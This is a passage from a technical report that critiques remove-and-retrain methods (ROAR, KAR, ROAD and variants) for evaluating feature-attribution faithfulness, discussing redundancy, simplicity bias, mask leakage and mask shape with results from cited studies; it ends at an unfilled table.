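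That inference holds only if the experimenter removes the whole redundant set with few other features in between. A faithful ranking often doesn't give this removal order, because it need not place a copy the model doesn't use near the top. In the split-credit example, the faithful method's curve is a straight line from 100% down to 50%, with no sudden drop even though A and B are perfect copies.

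Enough redundant information can also remain to support accurate predictions even at the highest removal level tested. In the ImageNet study, that level was 90%, and networks still reached 63.5% accuracy after losing that share of pixels at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR comparison on CIFAR-10 in which three methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, left accuracy intact until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell sooner with the other methods, and the paper concludes that the features they select "are indeed important". But a faithful ranking would also leave accuracy flat over a long range if unused pixels could replace the ones the network relied on.

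In a small experiment in the same paper, two methods with smooth attribution maps did slightly better than the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their own map, it performed similarly to the other two. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurring a map tends to lower retrained accuracy. A smooth map removes a pixel together with the neighbours that could replace it, much as splitting credit between A and B removes both copies.

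### Evidence from tabular data

Tables have far fewer features than images, which makes replacement easier to follow. In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, Salih (2025) fitted a model, scored the columns with SHAP (an attribution method based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players), removed the top column and refitted the model, then repeated these steps.

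One experiment used a logistic regression and 30,000 simulated examples with twenty features, fifteen of them informative. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.7899 with all the features. Removing the top two features, one after the other, left the score unchanged, and removing the third lowered it to 0.7539.

The design explains this pattern well. Salih generated the data with a function from the software library scikit-learn. By default, this function adds two columns that are weighted sums of the informative ones. He does not state how many such columns his data contained, but two would fit the results exactly. A logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of its columns. If two columns are redundant, it can lose almost any two of the seventeen useful ones and still form every weighted sum it could before, but removing a third destroys information. If this is right,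 the first two steps provide almost no evidence about SHAP, because removing two useful columns at random would have given the same F1 score.

Salih trained and tested each model on the same data. This is normally a serious flaw, but it matters little for a logistic regression with at most twenty features and 30,000 examples. His use of the F1 score is a bigger problem. In an experiment on health survey data, with equal numbers of people with and without diabetes, F1 rose from 0.5164 to 0.6716 when he removed the column for strokes. He suggests that the remaining features may work better without it, but removing a column should not improve a model's fit to its training data. A classifier that labels everyone as diabetic would get an F1 score of 0.667 on such data, so the rise may only mean that the weakened model labeled more people as diabetic.

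Salih's linear regression for wine quality is the clearest example. Removing alcohol content, the most important feature, lowered R², the share of variance that the model explains, from 0.292 to 0.264. Removing density, the next feature, lowered it to 0.145, a loss more than four times as large. Salih attributes the small first loss to density, which is also associated with quality. Alcohol seemed dispensable while density could replace it, as x1 did in the linear example while x2 remained.

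Salih concludes that permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error rises, suffers from the same problem. But the experiments he describes all involve retraining, so they do not test this. In the linear example, shuffling x1 raises the original model's error by 2 whatever the correlation between x1 and x2. Shuffling one of two correlated features raises the error less when the model has divided its weight between them, but in that case the model does rely less on each.

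Hama and colleagues may have seen the same effect in neural networks for regression. They ran ROAR with integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, on house prices in Bangalore and electron collisions recorded at CERN. As they removed features, starting with those ranked most important, the error rose in an almost straight line from its value with all features to its value with none. They had expected a steep rise at first, but removing the supposedly important features raised the error about as much as removing the others. They suggested that neither method could identify the important features, or that combinations of other features could replace most of them.

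Replacement is plausible for the CERN data. The network predicted the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from sixteen features, but only eight are independent. For each electron, the data include the momentum in three directions, plus the energy and several other quantities that physicists calculate from the momentum. A network that loses one of these features can often compute it from the rest.

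The original network's behaviour also suggests that the attributions were not worthless. In a deletion test, Hama and colleagues replaced the features of one collision with those of another, in the order each method ranked them, and recorded the network's output. The score was the area between the output curve and a straight line, with larger values better. Kernel SHAP scored 16.8 on average, integrated gradients 16.3 and a random order −0.3. Hama and colleagues caution that these scores are not comparable with ROAR scores, because ROAR concerns accuracy and the deletion test concerns individual predictions. The contrast therefore supports, but does not prove, the explanation that the retrained network used correlated features in place of the removed ones.

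### Which of several sufficient features a network uses

Redundancy undermines ROAR most when the original model uses one feature and ignores its substitutes. Whether networks instead spread their reliance evenly across redundant features is an empirical question. If they always did, a faithful ranking would place all the copies near the top, and ROAR would remove them together.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features were each enough to predict the label but differed in complexity. In one, a single cut-off on the simplest feature separated the two classes. On every other feature, the classes alternated in five bands, so a model needed several cut-offs. Networks of several architectures relied entirely on the simplest feature. Randomising it reduced their predictions to chance, while randomising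 all the others at once had no effect. When the researchers removed the simplest feature and trained new networks on the same number of examples, the new networks reached 100% accuracy using the other features.

This is in effect a ROAR experiment in which the correct attribution is known. A faithful attribution would identify the simplest feature, yet removing that feature and retraining would not lower accuracy.

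Each image in a second dataset had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. Yet one of these architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when the researchers trained it to tell cars from trucks in the photographs alone. Removing the digits and retraining should therefore lower accuracy by about five percentage points, although the original networks would have to guess without the digits.

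In a third dataset, the simplest feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data. New networks trained without it reached 100%. Removing the only feature the original networks used would therefore raise accuracy after retraining by about five points, and a perfectly faithful attribution would score poorly on ROAR.

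Later research supports a bias toward simple features but gives less reason to expect such extreme results everywhere. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier researchers had demonstrated the effect on semi-synthetic data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature in natural data. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the proofs to data that no single straight boundary can separate, but acknowledges that a thorough theory is still lacking.

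*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties that affect which features a network relies on. Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. When two features each agreed with the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was easier to extract. If a feature's advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one experiment, objects that covered more of the image counted as more available, and the image classifier ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive.

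Availability is hard to judge in advance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing accounts of what makes a feature simple, including low frequency and how easily a linear model can read the feature from an untrained network. When two features in a natural dataset are redundant, an experimenter therefore cannot safely assume which one the network uses.

The choice also depends on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by comparing learning with data compression. Describing the labels of N examples takes L bits for the model itself plus D extra bits per example for its errors, a total of L + N·D. A complex model has a larger L but may have a smaller D. It gives the shorter description once N exceeds

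(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

A network should use the simple feature when it has little data and switch to the more predictive one when it has enough. If the two features are equally predictive, the denominator is zero and the network never switches. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' observation that networks use only the simplest feature.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits that a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the label, and colour gave an easy but unreliable clue. Some versions added a watermark that predicted the label better than shape did, but it was harder to learn, and its link with the label could break down in data from new sources. The researchers measured reliance on a feature without retraining the network, by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording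 the loss of accuracy. As the training set grew, networks shifted from colour to shape and, in the versions with a watermark, later from shape to the watermark. The predicted and observed training-set sizes for these shifts had a correlation of 0.976. But the shifts were gradual, and near them a network could use both features. The researchers expect more of this mixed use in real tasks, where many features are only partly predictive.

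A faithful ranking of a network's features will therefore often leave out some of the available substitutes, though seldom as cleanly as in the 2020 datasets. The new networks in a ROAR experiment are trained on a different set of features, and can learn to use substitutes that the original network did not.

### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, redesigned ROAR to deal with redundancy. They worked with language models, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed a token by replacing it with a mask symbol. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful attribution would rank that word first, but a model retrained without it can still judge the review from "liked".

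Their procedure, recursive ROAR, recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining:

1. Score the tokens with the original model and mask the top 10% in each text.
2. Train a new model on the masked texts.
3. Apply the attribution method to this new model, and mask the next 10% according to its scores. Tokens that are already masked stay masked.
4. Repeat, and compare the performance curve with one for randomly masked tokens.

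Hooker and colleagues had suggested recomputing the scores for decision stumps, and Madsen and colleagues made this the standard procedure in recursive ROAR. If a method does no better than random masking in ordinary ROAR, the method may be unfaithful or the data may be redundant. If it does no better in recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the method is not faithful.

The new procedure corrects the reversals described above. In the linear example with r = 0.99, a faithful method ranks x1 first, and removing x1 raises the error by only 0.02. The retrained model then relies on x2, so the recomputed attribution ranks x2 first, and removing x2 brings the total rise to 1. The faithful method now produces the best of the six orders instead of the fifth best. In the split-credit example, the procedure removes A and then B, and accuracy falls to 50% after two steps.

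However, the unfaithful method in that example does equally well. It scores A and B equally, so recursive ROAR removes one of them and then the other in the next round. Even a method that gave all the credit to B, which the original model ignores, would get the same curve, as long as it credited A once B was gone and the new model had to use A. Recursive ROAR no longer penalises a method for being right about the original model, but it cannot distinguish that method from the wrong ones.

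Madsen and colleagues validated the procedure on the artificial dataset of sixteen features, taking the weights of a linear model as the attribution. Recursive ROAR matched the curve for the true order of importance, and ordinary ROAR did worse. The mathematics suggests why. If ε is a separate draw for each feature, the least-squares weight of feature i is proportional to

a_i − c·d_i, where c = (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01).

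The twelve uninformative features have a_i = 0 but still get a weight of −c·d_i, because the model uses them to cancel the shared noise. An informative feature with a small a_i can rank below them. As the stronger informative features are removed, c tends to shrink, and the last informative feature usually rises to the top of the recomputed ranking.

The "true" order in this test ranks features by how much information they carry about the label. The first set of weights correctly shows what the original model relies on, and recursive ROAR matched the true order by replacing these weights with those of later models. The test therefore shows that recursive ROAR finds information in the data, but it doesn't show how well the method measures the original model's reliance.

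On real texts, ROAR and recursive ROAR differed most for a set of hospital records labelled for diabetes. The records are repetitive and long, averaging more than 2,000 tokens. For both architectures in the study, plain gradients beat random masking on these records only under recursive ROAR.

The results also depend on how many tokens are masked at each step, because one large step can leave copies of the same information behind. On the diabetes records, using integrated gradients to rank tokens, the language model RoBERTa scored 65% after 10% of the tokens, about 51, were masked at once. It scored 55% after only ten tokens were masked one at a time, with retraining after each. On a set of question-answering puzzles, using gradients, it scored 65% after about 30 tokens were masked at once and 30% after ten were masked one at a time. Madsen and colleagues found that their general conclusions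 held with the smaller steps, but one training run per token takes too much computation for long texts.

Each round of retraining adds another model to the evaluation. Only the first 10% of the text's tokens to be masked are chosen by explaining the original model. When half the text is masked, four fifths of the masked tokens were chosen using explanations of models trained on incomplete texts. The procedure resembles recursive feature elimination, an older technique that repeatedly retrains a model and drops features to find a useful subset. Hooker and colleagues had distinguished ROAR from recursive feature elimination because the older technique estimates importance itself, while ROAR evaluates estimates made by other methods.

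The DFKI catalogue describes a related test by Salih and colleagues, which also recomputes the attributions after each removal but compares the rankings instead of the accuracies. The test treats a large change in the ranking as a lack of robustness, but such a change can be correct. When a model that uses B replaces one that uses A, a faithful method has to move B from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

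Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that because recursive ROAR retrains the model, it can evaluate faithfulness only for an architecture, not for a specific trained model. Their confidence intervals, based on five training runs, indicate what to expect from training a model of that type on that task. This can help a researcher choose an attribution method for future models, but someone who has to explain one model already in use learns only how the method tends to perform on similar models.

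## Label information in the removal mask

Redundancy keeps retrained accuracy high because the remaining pixels still contain information about the label. The pattern of removed pixels can also keep it high. An attribution method usually selects different pixels in each image depending on what the image shows, so a new network can learn to recognise a class by the shape or position of the removed areas. This is called mask leakage, and under ROAR it can make a correct attribution look wrong.

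### How a hole can give the class away

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores. ROAR paints over the object, which leaves a grey patch on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A new network only has to locate the patch to tell the classes apart, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a poor score.

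In KAR, high accuracy counts in a method's favour, so leakage can give a useless method a high score. Rong and colleagues imagine a method that removes pixels starting from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can infer the class from where the pixels are missing, so the method gets the best possible KAR score without identifying anything important.

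Removal can add label information to the pixels that survive, but the altered image cannot have more mutual information with the label than the intact image had, because the experimenter computes it from the intact image and the original model. The exception is when the experimenter uses the true label to decide which class score to explain, because the mask may then depend on the label directly. Removal can also make the information easier to use. In the encrypted-message example of Xu and colleagues, decryption adds no mutual information, yet it helps a reader who cannot break the code. Similarly, a mask can contain the results of the original network's computation in a form that a new network learns easily.

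Leakage also requires masks that differ between examples. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a paper on attribution for tabular data, describes a version of ROAR that uses the same mask for every row. The experimenter averages each column's scores over the training rows, ranks the columns once, and replaces the top columns with their means in every row. On census data, this gives a single ranking of 104 columns for all 36,177 training rows. The mask therefore contains no information about any row's label, but the test can evaluate only the average ranking, not the explanation of an individual prediction.

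Leakage can only raise the best accuracy that a model can reach on the altered data. It can therefore hide a genuine fall in accuracy but cannot cause one, so the proof that such a fall shows reliance still holds.

### Splitting the result into three terms

Rong and colleagues express the problem as an identity. Write X′ for the altered image, Y for the label and M for the mask. Then

I(X′;Y) = I(X′;Y|M) + I(M;Y) − I(M;Y|X′).

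The left side is the evaluation outcome, the information about the label in the altered image. Retrained accuracy is a rough measure of it. The terms on the right are:

- Feature information, I(X′;Y|M), is what the altered image adds about the label for someone who already knows the mask.
- Mask information, I(M;Y), is what the mask reveals about the label on its own.
- The mitigator, I(M;Y|X′), is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image.

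The identity holds because the information that the image and mask together carry about the label can be written as a sum in two ways. Counting the image first gives I(X′;Y) + I(M;Y|X′), and counting the mask first gives I(M;Y) + I(X′;Y|M).

In the left-or-right example, suppose both classes are equally common, so the label contains 1 bit, and the background is the same in both. If the fill is grey, the mask is visible in the altered image and the mitigator is 0. If the fill matches the background perfectly, the altered image doesn't reveal where the object was. Knowing the mask would then add the full bit about the label, so the mitigator cancels the mask information.

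| What the experimenter does | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the object, grey fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Removes the object, invisible fill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Removes the left half of every image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Removes the object but not its shadow, invisible fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The last row shows a limit of the identity: when the pixels and the mask contain the same information, the identity includes it in the mask term. In this row, the object casts a shadow that remains after the removal and shows which side the object was on. The label information comes from real pixels, yet all three terms are the same as in the first row, where it comes from the grey patch. Feature information is 0 because the shadow adds nothing for someone who already knows the mask.

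The terms alone therefore cannot prove leakage. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by making the fill invisible, which lowers accuracy to 50% in the first case and leaves it at 100% in the last.

The amount of information a clue shares with the label also determines only a range for the best possible accuracy. For two equally common classes and I bits of shared information, Rong and colleagues give a lower limit of (I + 1)/2 and an upper limit of H⁻¹(1 − I), where H⁻¹ converts an uncertainty in bits into the accuracy of guessing the more likely class. The watermark described earlier shares about 0.19 bits with the label, so the limits are 59% and 75%. Its actual accuracy is 75%, the top of that range. Another clue with the same amount of information could give much lower accuracy, so a small difference in retrained accuracy need not reflect a difference in information.

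### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues looked for leakage on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their original model, a ResNet-18, classified about 85% of intact test images correctly. They made masks with eight attribution methods: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with each of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

New networks trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients. The pattern of selected pixels was therefore nearly as useful for recognising the class as the photographs.

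This information leaks only if a network can also recover the mask from the altered image. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify the replaced pixels, and its error rate was almost zero when all replaced pixels had the same fill value. They concluded that the mitigator was negligible and that leakage had fundamentally influenced many earlier evaluations.

The experiment shows that the masks contain a great deal of label information and that a constant fill makes them visible. It gives less support to the further claim that the surviving pixel values play no important role. Training on masks alone shows what a network can learn from them, but a network trained on altered photographs also has the surviving pixels and could use either source. Much of the label information may be in both. Hiding the mask and retraining gives a better idea of how much accuracy depends on seeing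 it.

### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with an estimate from its eight neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. On CIFAR-10 the correlation is 0.89 for pixels that share a side and 0.82 for diagonal neighbours. The method, noisy linear imputation, works as follows:

1. Set each removed pixel equal to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. The weights add up to 1.
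2. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, treat them as unknowns too. This gives one linear equation for each removed pixel.
3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by checking whether they are exact averages.

The network that looked for replaced pixels did much worse with this fill. A generative model that filled in plausible content hid the masks even better, but it took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added new features, such as markings on a dog.

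No fill can guarantee that the mask and the altered image are independent. If the mask and the surviving pixels both depend on the class, they must share some information about it. Rong and colleagues therefore aim only to minimize this shared information.

The table gives their percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients scored the pixels, and the highest-scored pixels were removed first. Random guessing would give 10%.

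| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, constant fill (ROAR) | 74.94 | 75.62 | 74.95 | 73.73 | 65.18 |
| New network, noisy linear fill | 69.72 | 67.28 | 67.52 | 66.46 | 60.37 |
| Original network, constant fill | 44.06 | 21.99 | 14.67 | 11.50 | 10.90 |
| Original network, noisy linear fill (ROAD) | 67.66 | 54.05 | 45.63 | 36.87 | 24.55 |

Under ROAR, accuracy is the same after removing half the pixels as after removing a tenth. Hiding the mask by replacing the grey fill with a linear one lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Anyone who can locate the grey pixels can compute the linear fill from the surviving ones, so the linear version contains no label information that the grey version lacks. The difference therefore comes from the visibility of the mask or from how well training went. But about 67% accuracy remains at the middle removal levels,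 so most of the retrained network's success comes from pixel values, unless the hidden masks still leak a lot of label information.

The fill had a larger effect on the ranking of the methods. Rong and colleagues compared the rankings from ROAR and KAR across all eight methods. With a constant fill, the rank correlation was −0.01, although a method that is good at finding important pixels might be expected to do well in both tests. Among the four methods based on integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last under ROAR and first under KAR. Leakage would produce this pattern, since a mask that reveals the label hurts a method under ROAR and helps it under KAR. With noisy linear imputation, SmoothGrad came first in both tests, and the correlation for all eight methods rose to 0.61.

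Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the original inconsistency, but their results without retraining complicate this explanation. When they scored the original network with a constant fill, removing pixels in the two opposite orders gave rankings with a correlation of 0.01. Noisy linear imputation raised this to 0.58. The original network had never been trained on masked images, so it could not have learned which masks went with which classes. It might still have classified a grey silhouette as a dog, but distribution shift is at least as plausible a cause of the low correlation. The linear fill both hides the mask and makes the image look more natural, so the rise in correlation does not show which change mattered.

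The linear fill also raised the correlation between the rankings from the original and retrained networks, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the lowest-scored were. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Their resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses noisy linear imputation and scores the original model. Evaluating one method took them 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 with ROAR.

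In this report's terms, ROAD is a deletion test with a better fill. Its ranking of the methods agrees closely with the ranking from retraining, but the accuracies differ. With the linear fill and half the pixels removed (third column of figures in the table above), the retrained network is right 67.5% of the time and the original 45.6%. With 90% removed, the gap is almost 36 points. Retraining lets a network adapt to the blurred patches and use pixels that the original neglected, so the two accuracies measure different things even when they rank the methods the same way.

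The gains were also less consistent on Food 101. The rankings from original and retrained networks again agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in either order of removal. But rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of only 0.26 with retraining and −0.03 under ROAD. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding important ones.

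### Mask shape and the amount destroyed

A mask also determines how much of the image's own information survives. Song and colleagues isolated this effect by removing either random pixels or random rectangles. At the highest removal level, retrained accuracy was about 62% with random pixels and about 5% with random rectangles. Both masks are model-blind, meaning they can be made without access to the original model. They are also independent of the label, so their mask information is zero and leakage cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

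The correlation between neighbouring pixels suggests why the difference is so large. In CIFAR-10 this correlation is 0.89, so a single adjacent pixel can predict 0.89², or 79%, of a missing pixel's variance. If we assume for simplicity that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, then ten pixels inside a hole, the nearest surviving pixel predicts only about 10% of the variance. Most missing pixels are close to a surviving pixel when the mask is scattered, but many are far from one when it is compact.

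Total variation gives a measure of how scattered a mask is. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values, so for a mask of zeros and ones it counts the borders between removed and kept pixels. A removed square of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 such borders. The same 100 pixels have 400 if no two of them touch. Song and colleagues compared total variation with retrained accuracy across attribution methods on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At each of three removal levels, they fitted a straight line:

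| R² of the fitted line | Birds | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pixels removed | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 30% of pixels removed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 50% of pixels removed | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A mask's total variation, a simple measure of its shape, accounts for at least 82% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, with lower total variation giving lower accuracy. Someone could therefore predict most of a ROAR ranking from the masks' shapes without consulting the original model. This doesn't prove that shape causes the whole ranking, because the methods that produce compact masks might also describe the model best.

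The smoothing experiments described earlier changed the shape directly. They made only small changes, using either a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel or a filter that took the highest value in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Both filters usually reduced total variation and retrained accuracy together. The exception was Grad-CAM, for which the results were inconclusive. Grad-CAM computes its map from a network's internal layers at low resolution and then enlarges it, so its maps are already smooth and further smoothing changes them little. This fits the explanation that smoothness drives the improvement.

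The same tendency appeared under ROAD, where the two kinds of smoothing lowered accuracy in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons, compared with 74 and 76 under ROAR. Filling in the removed pixels to hide the mask does not restore the information that a compact mask destroys. Noisy linear imputation works best for isolated pixels with surviving neighbours on every side, so it puts scattered masks at a particular disadvantage.

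Mask leakage and compact holes can therefore move a ROAR score in opposite directions. A mask that exactly covers a bird removes the colours and markings inside the outline, which lowers retrained accuracy, but it also shows the outline, which may raise accuracy. The net effect depends on the dataset and the fill as well as the attribution.

### Does smoothing make a map worse?

ROAR usually gives a smoothed map a better score than the map it came from, even though the smoothed map contains no more information about the model, by the data processing inequality. Song and colleagues' two-feature example proves that such a reversal can happen even without leakage. In that example, the processed map always ranks X1 first, so ROAR removes the same feature from every input and the mask contains no label information.

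The photographs are harder to interpret, because a map can lose information and still become more accurate. Suppose an attribution method estimates the reliance on each pixel with a random error of variance σ². Averaging the scores of n neighbouring pixels discards the differences between them, but it also averages out their errors. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error for a pixel changes from σ² to

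b² + σ²/n,

where b is the difference between the true average reliance in the neighbourhood and the true reliance on that pixel. Averaging nine pixels improves the estimate whenever b² is less than 8σ²/9. The original scores still contain more information in the technical sense, since anyone could compute the average from them, but ROAR ranks the pixels by the scores as they stand.

Research on gradients suggests that this can happen in practice. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient-based maps contain fine-grained patterns that come partly from the network's design. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, produces a checkerboard in the gradient. A similar pattern appeared in an untrained network, so it need not reflect anything learned from the data. When the researchers filtered out the finest patterns, every gradient-based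 method they tested improved. They measured this on the original model by adding the top-ranked pixels to a blank image, deleting them from the real one, and taking the difference between the model's scores in the two cases.

That result is not conclusive either. Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter's strength to maximise the same kind of score on training images, and a test that deletes pixels may itself favour compact masks. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that smoothing can make a map look clearer but less faithful to the original model. A gradient is also exact for very small changes to a pixel, and becomes a noisy estimate only when used to predict the effect of a large change, such as replacing the pixel with grey.

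The smoothing experiments therefore don't show whether smoothed maps score higher on ROAR because they are more accurate or despite being less accurate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias. Because it isn't based on any estimate of pixel importance, its advantage over scattered pixels can't come from averaging out estimation error or from information about the network.

This also weakens random masking as a control. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, and they expect a faithful attribution to lower accuracy substantially more than random masking does. Removing a random rectangle also does this, by more than 56 percentage points at the highest removal level. A better control would match the shape of the masks too, for example by removing randomly placed patches with the same total variation.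 In the 2019 study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects. Their large lead may partly reflect information about the network, but a comparison with scattered pixels cannot separate that from the effect of shape.

The recent paper *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* has the same difficulty. It supplements its ROAR result with ROAD scores on ImageNet, where its method came first on all three networks tested. The method aims to produce coherent maps with less fine-grained noise. Since smoothing tends to improve scores under both tests, the ROAD win does not independently confirm the ROAR win. The paper also reports using a "fixed imputer" for ROAD. If this means a constant fill value, the test lacked the noisy linear imputation that distinguishes ROAD from an ordinary deletion test.

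In the version of their paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR ranking is not sufficient evidence that a map contains more information about the model. They do not want researchers to abandon ROAR or ROAD, but they recommend reporting total variation alongside the scores and advise against using ROAR as the only criterion. Their experiments concern images, and they caution that the bias may take a different form in text or graphs, where "neighbouring" features need not resemble each other.

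### Removing directions instead of pixels

Another objection is to using pixels as the unit of removal. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) treats an image as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel. ROAR can only move the point parallel to these axes. Suppose two classes differ slightly in every pixel, and any one pixel is enough to tell them apart. ROAR must then remove every pixel before accuracy falls. Rotating the axes can put the whole difference in a single coordinate, and removing that coordinate is then enough to lower accuracy. The data have the same geometry in both cases, but ROAR gives different results.

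Park and colleagues also point out that ROAR ignores differences in score among the pixels it removes together. They illustrate both problems with two artificial classes in 64 dimensions. Each coordinate averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. They added increasing amounts of noise to a correct attribution, and neither ROAR nor a retrained version of ROAD detected any difference. This is because one remaining coordinate is enough for about 97% accuracy, so the order in which the others are removed hardly matters.

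The example is less damaging to ROAR as a test of pixel rankings, because all 64 coordinates are equally important and no ranking of them is better than another. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels can be reasonable for ranking individual pixels.

Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the attribution from the image, which moves the image along the attribution's direction. This creates a new form of leakage, because a retrained network can learn to recognise the subtracted pattern. When Park and colleagues tested GOAR without a correction, every attribution method scored worse than a random direction. To correct for the leakage, they add a little noise to the altered image and pass it through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, which brings the image closer to natural data. They acknowledge that this takes substantial computation and may fail to remove smooth, large-scale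 patterns. GOAR also retrains the classifier, so even with a perfect correction it would measure what a new model can learn from the altered data.

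## Keep-and-retrain and features with negative scores

Keep-and-retrain (KAR) trains the new network on only the highest-scored pixels, so high accuracy counts in an attribution method's favour. Sarpong and Commey call it the dual of ROAR and defend both tests. Cai and colleagues prefer KAR in the version of their paper published at the AAAI 2026 conference. They argue that features with negative scores distort ROAR but not KAR, and that KAR comes closer to the original model's behaviour.

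### What follows from a KAR score

KAR measures whether the kept features are enough to predict the label. As with ROAR, we learn about the original model only if accuracy falls. If the best model on the kept features is less accurate than the original, the original used something outside them. If accuracy holds, the kept features are enough, but the original may have used other features. The same limit applies to partial-input baselines, which are models trained on only part of each input.

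A method does well under ROAR when accuracy falls, which is the informative case, but it does well under KAR when accuracy holds, which doesn't show what the original model used. KAR can therefore disprove the claim that a set of features contains everything the original model used, but can't confirm it.

In the earlier example with two identical features, suppose the original model uses only A but an attribution method assigns all the importance to B. A new model trained on B alone is 100% accurate, so the method gets a perfect KAR score even though the original model never used B. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a keep test that would catch this error, because it measures the original model's accuracy without retraining.

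KAR has one advantage over ROAR. If the kept features include everything the original model uses, the original weights still produce the same outputs, so a well-trained new model can't be less accurate. Redundancy therefore can't hurt a faithful attribution once the experimenter keeps enough features. The model in the earlier linear example uses x1 and x3 but not x2, which has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. The faithful order x1, x3, x2 came fifth of six under ROAR but comes first under KAR. Keeping x1 alone raises the error by 0.09, and keeping x3 as well removes the rise. But the order x2, x3, x1 comes second, with rises of 0.11 after keeping one feature and 0.02 after keeping two, although it puts the unused feature first and the most important one last.

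A faithful ranking can still lose when the experimenter keeps fewer features than the model uses. Suppose a model correctly predicts

0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.4·x3,

where x1 and x2 are identical, x3 is independent of them, and all three have variance 1. Setting one feature to its mean raises the original model's error by 0.25 for x1 or x2 and by 0.16 for x3, so a faithful ranking puts x3 last. Keeping the top two features then raises the retrained error by 0.16. Keeping x1 and x3 instead costs nothing, because a new model can double the weight on x1.

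Some early users of KAR did not present it as a test of reliance. *NormLime* (2019) introduces an attribution method and evaluates it with KAR on handwritten digits. It explains that retraining is needed to measure a feature's importance to prediction "rather than how much one trained model relies on" it. The paper concludes that its explanations are "faithful to the problem at hand", which is a claim about the task, not the network.

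### KAR in the 2019 study

Hooker and colleagues reported KAR in an appendix and called it "a poor discriminator between estimators". On Food 101, the accuracies for their twelve main methods spanned 16 percentage points when they kept the top 10% of pixels, but 75 points when they removed the top 90%. They concluded that it is easier to choose pixels to preserve than to find the pixels whose removal does the most damage. Redundancy would make choosing pixels to preserve easier, since many different selections can then be enough to predict the label.

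Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the two tests can be read as comparing opposite ends of the same ranking. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Pixels kept | Birdsnap, top 10% (KAR) | Birdsnap, bottom 10% (ROAR) | Food 101, top 10% (KAR) | Food 101, bottom 10% (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
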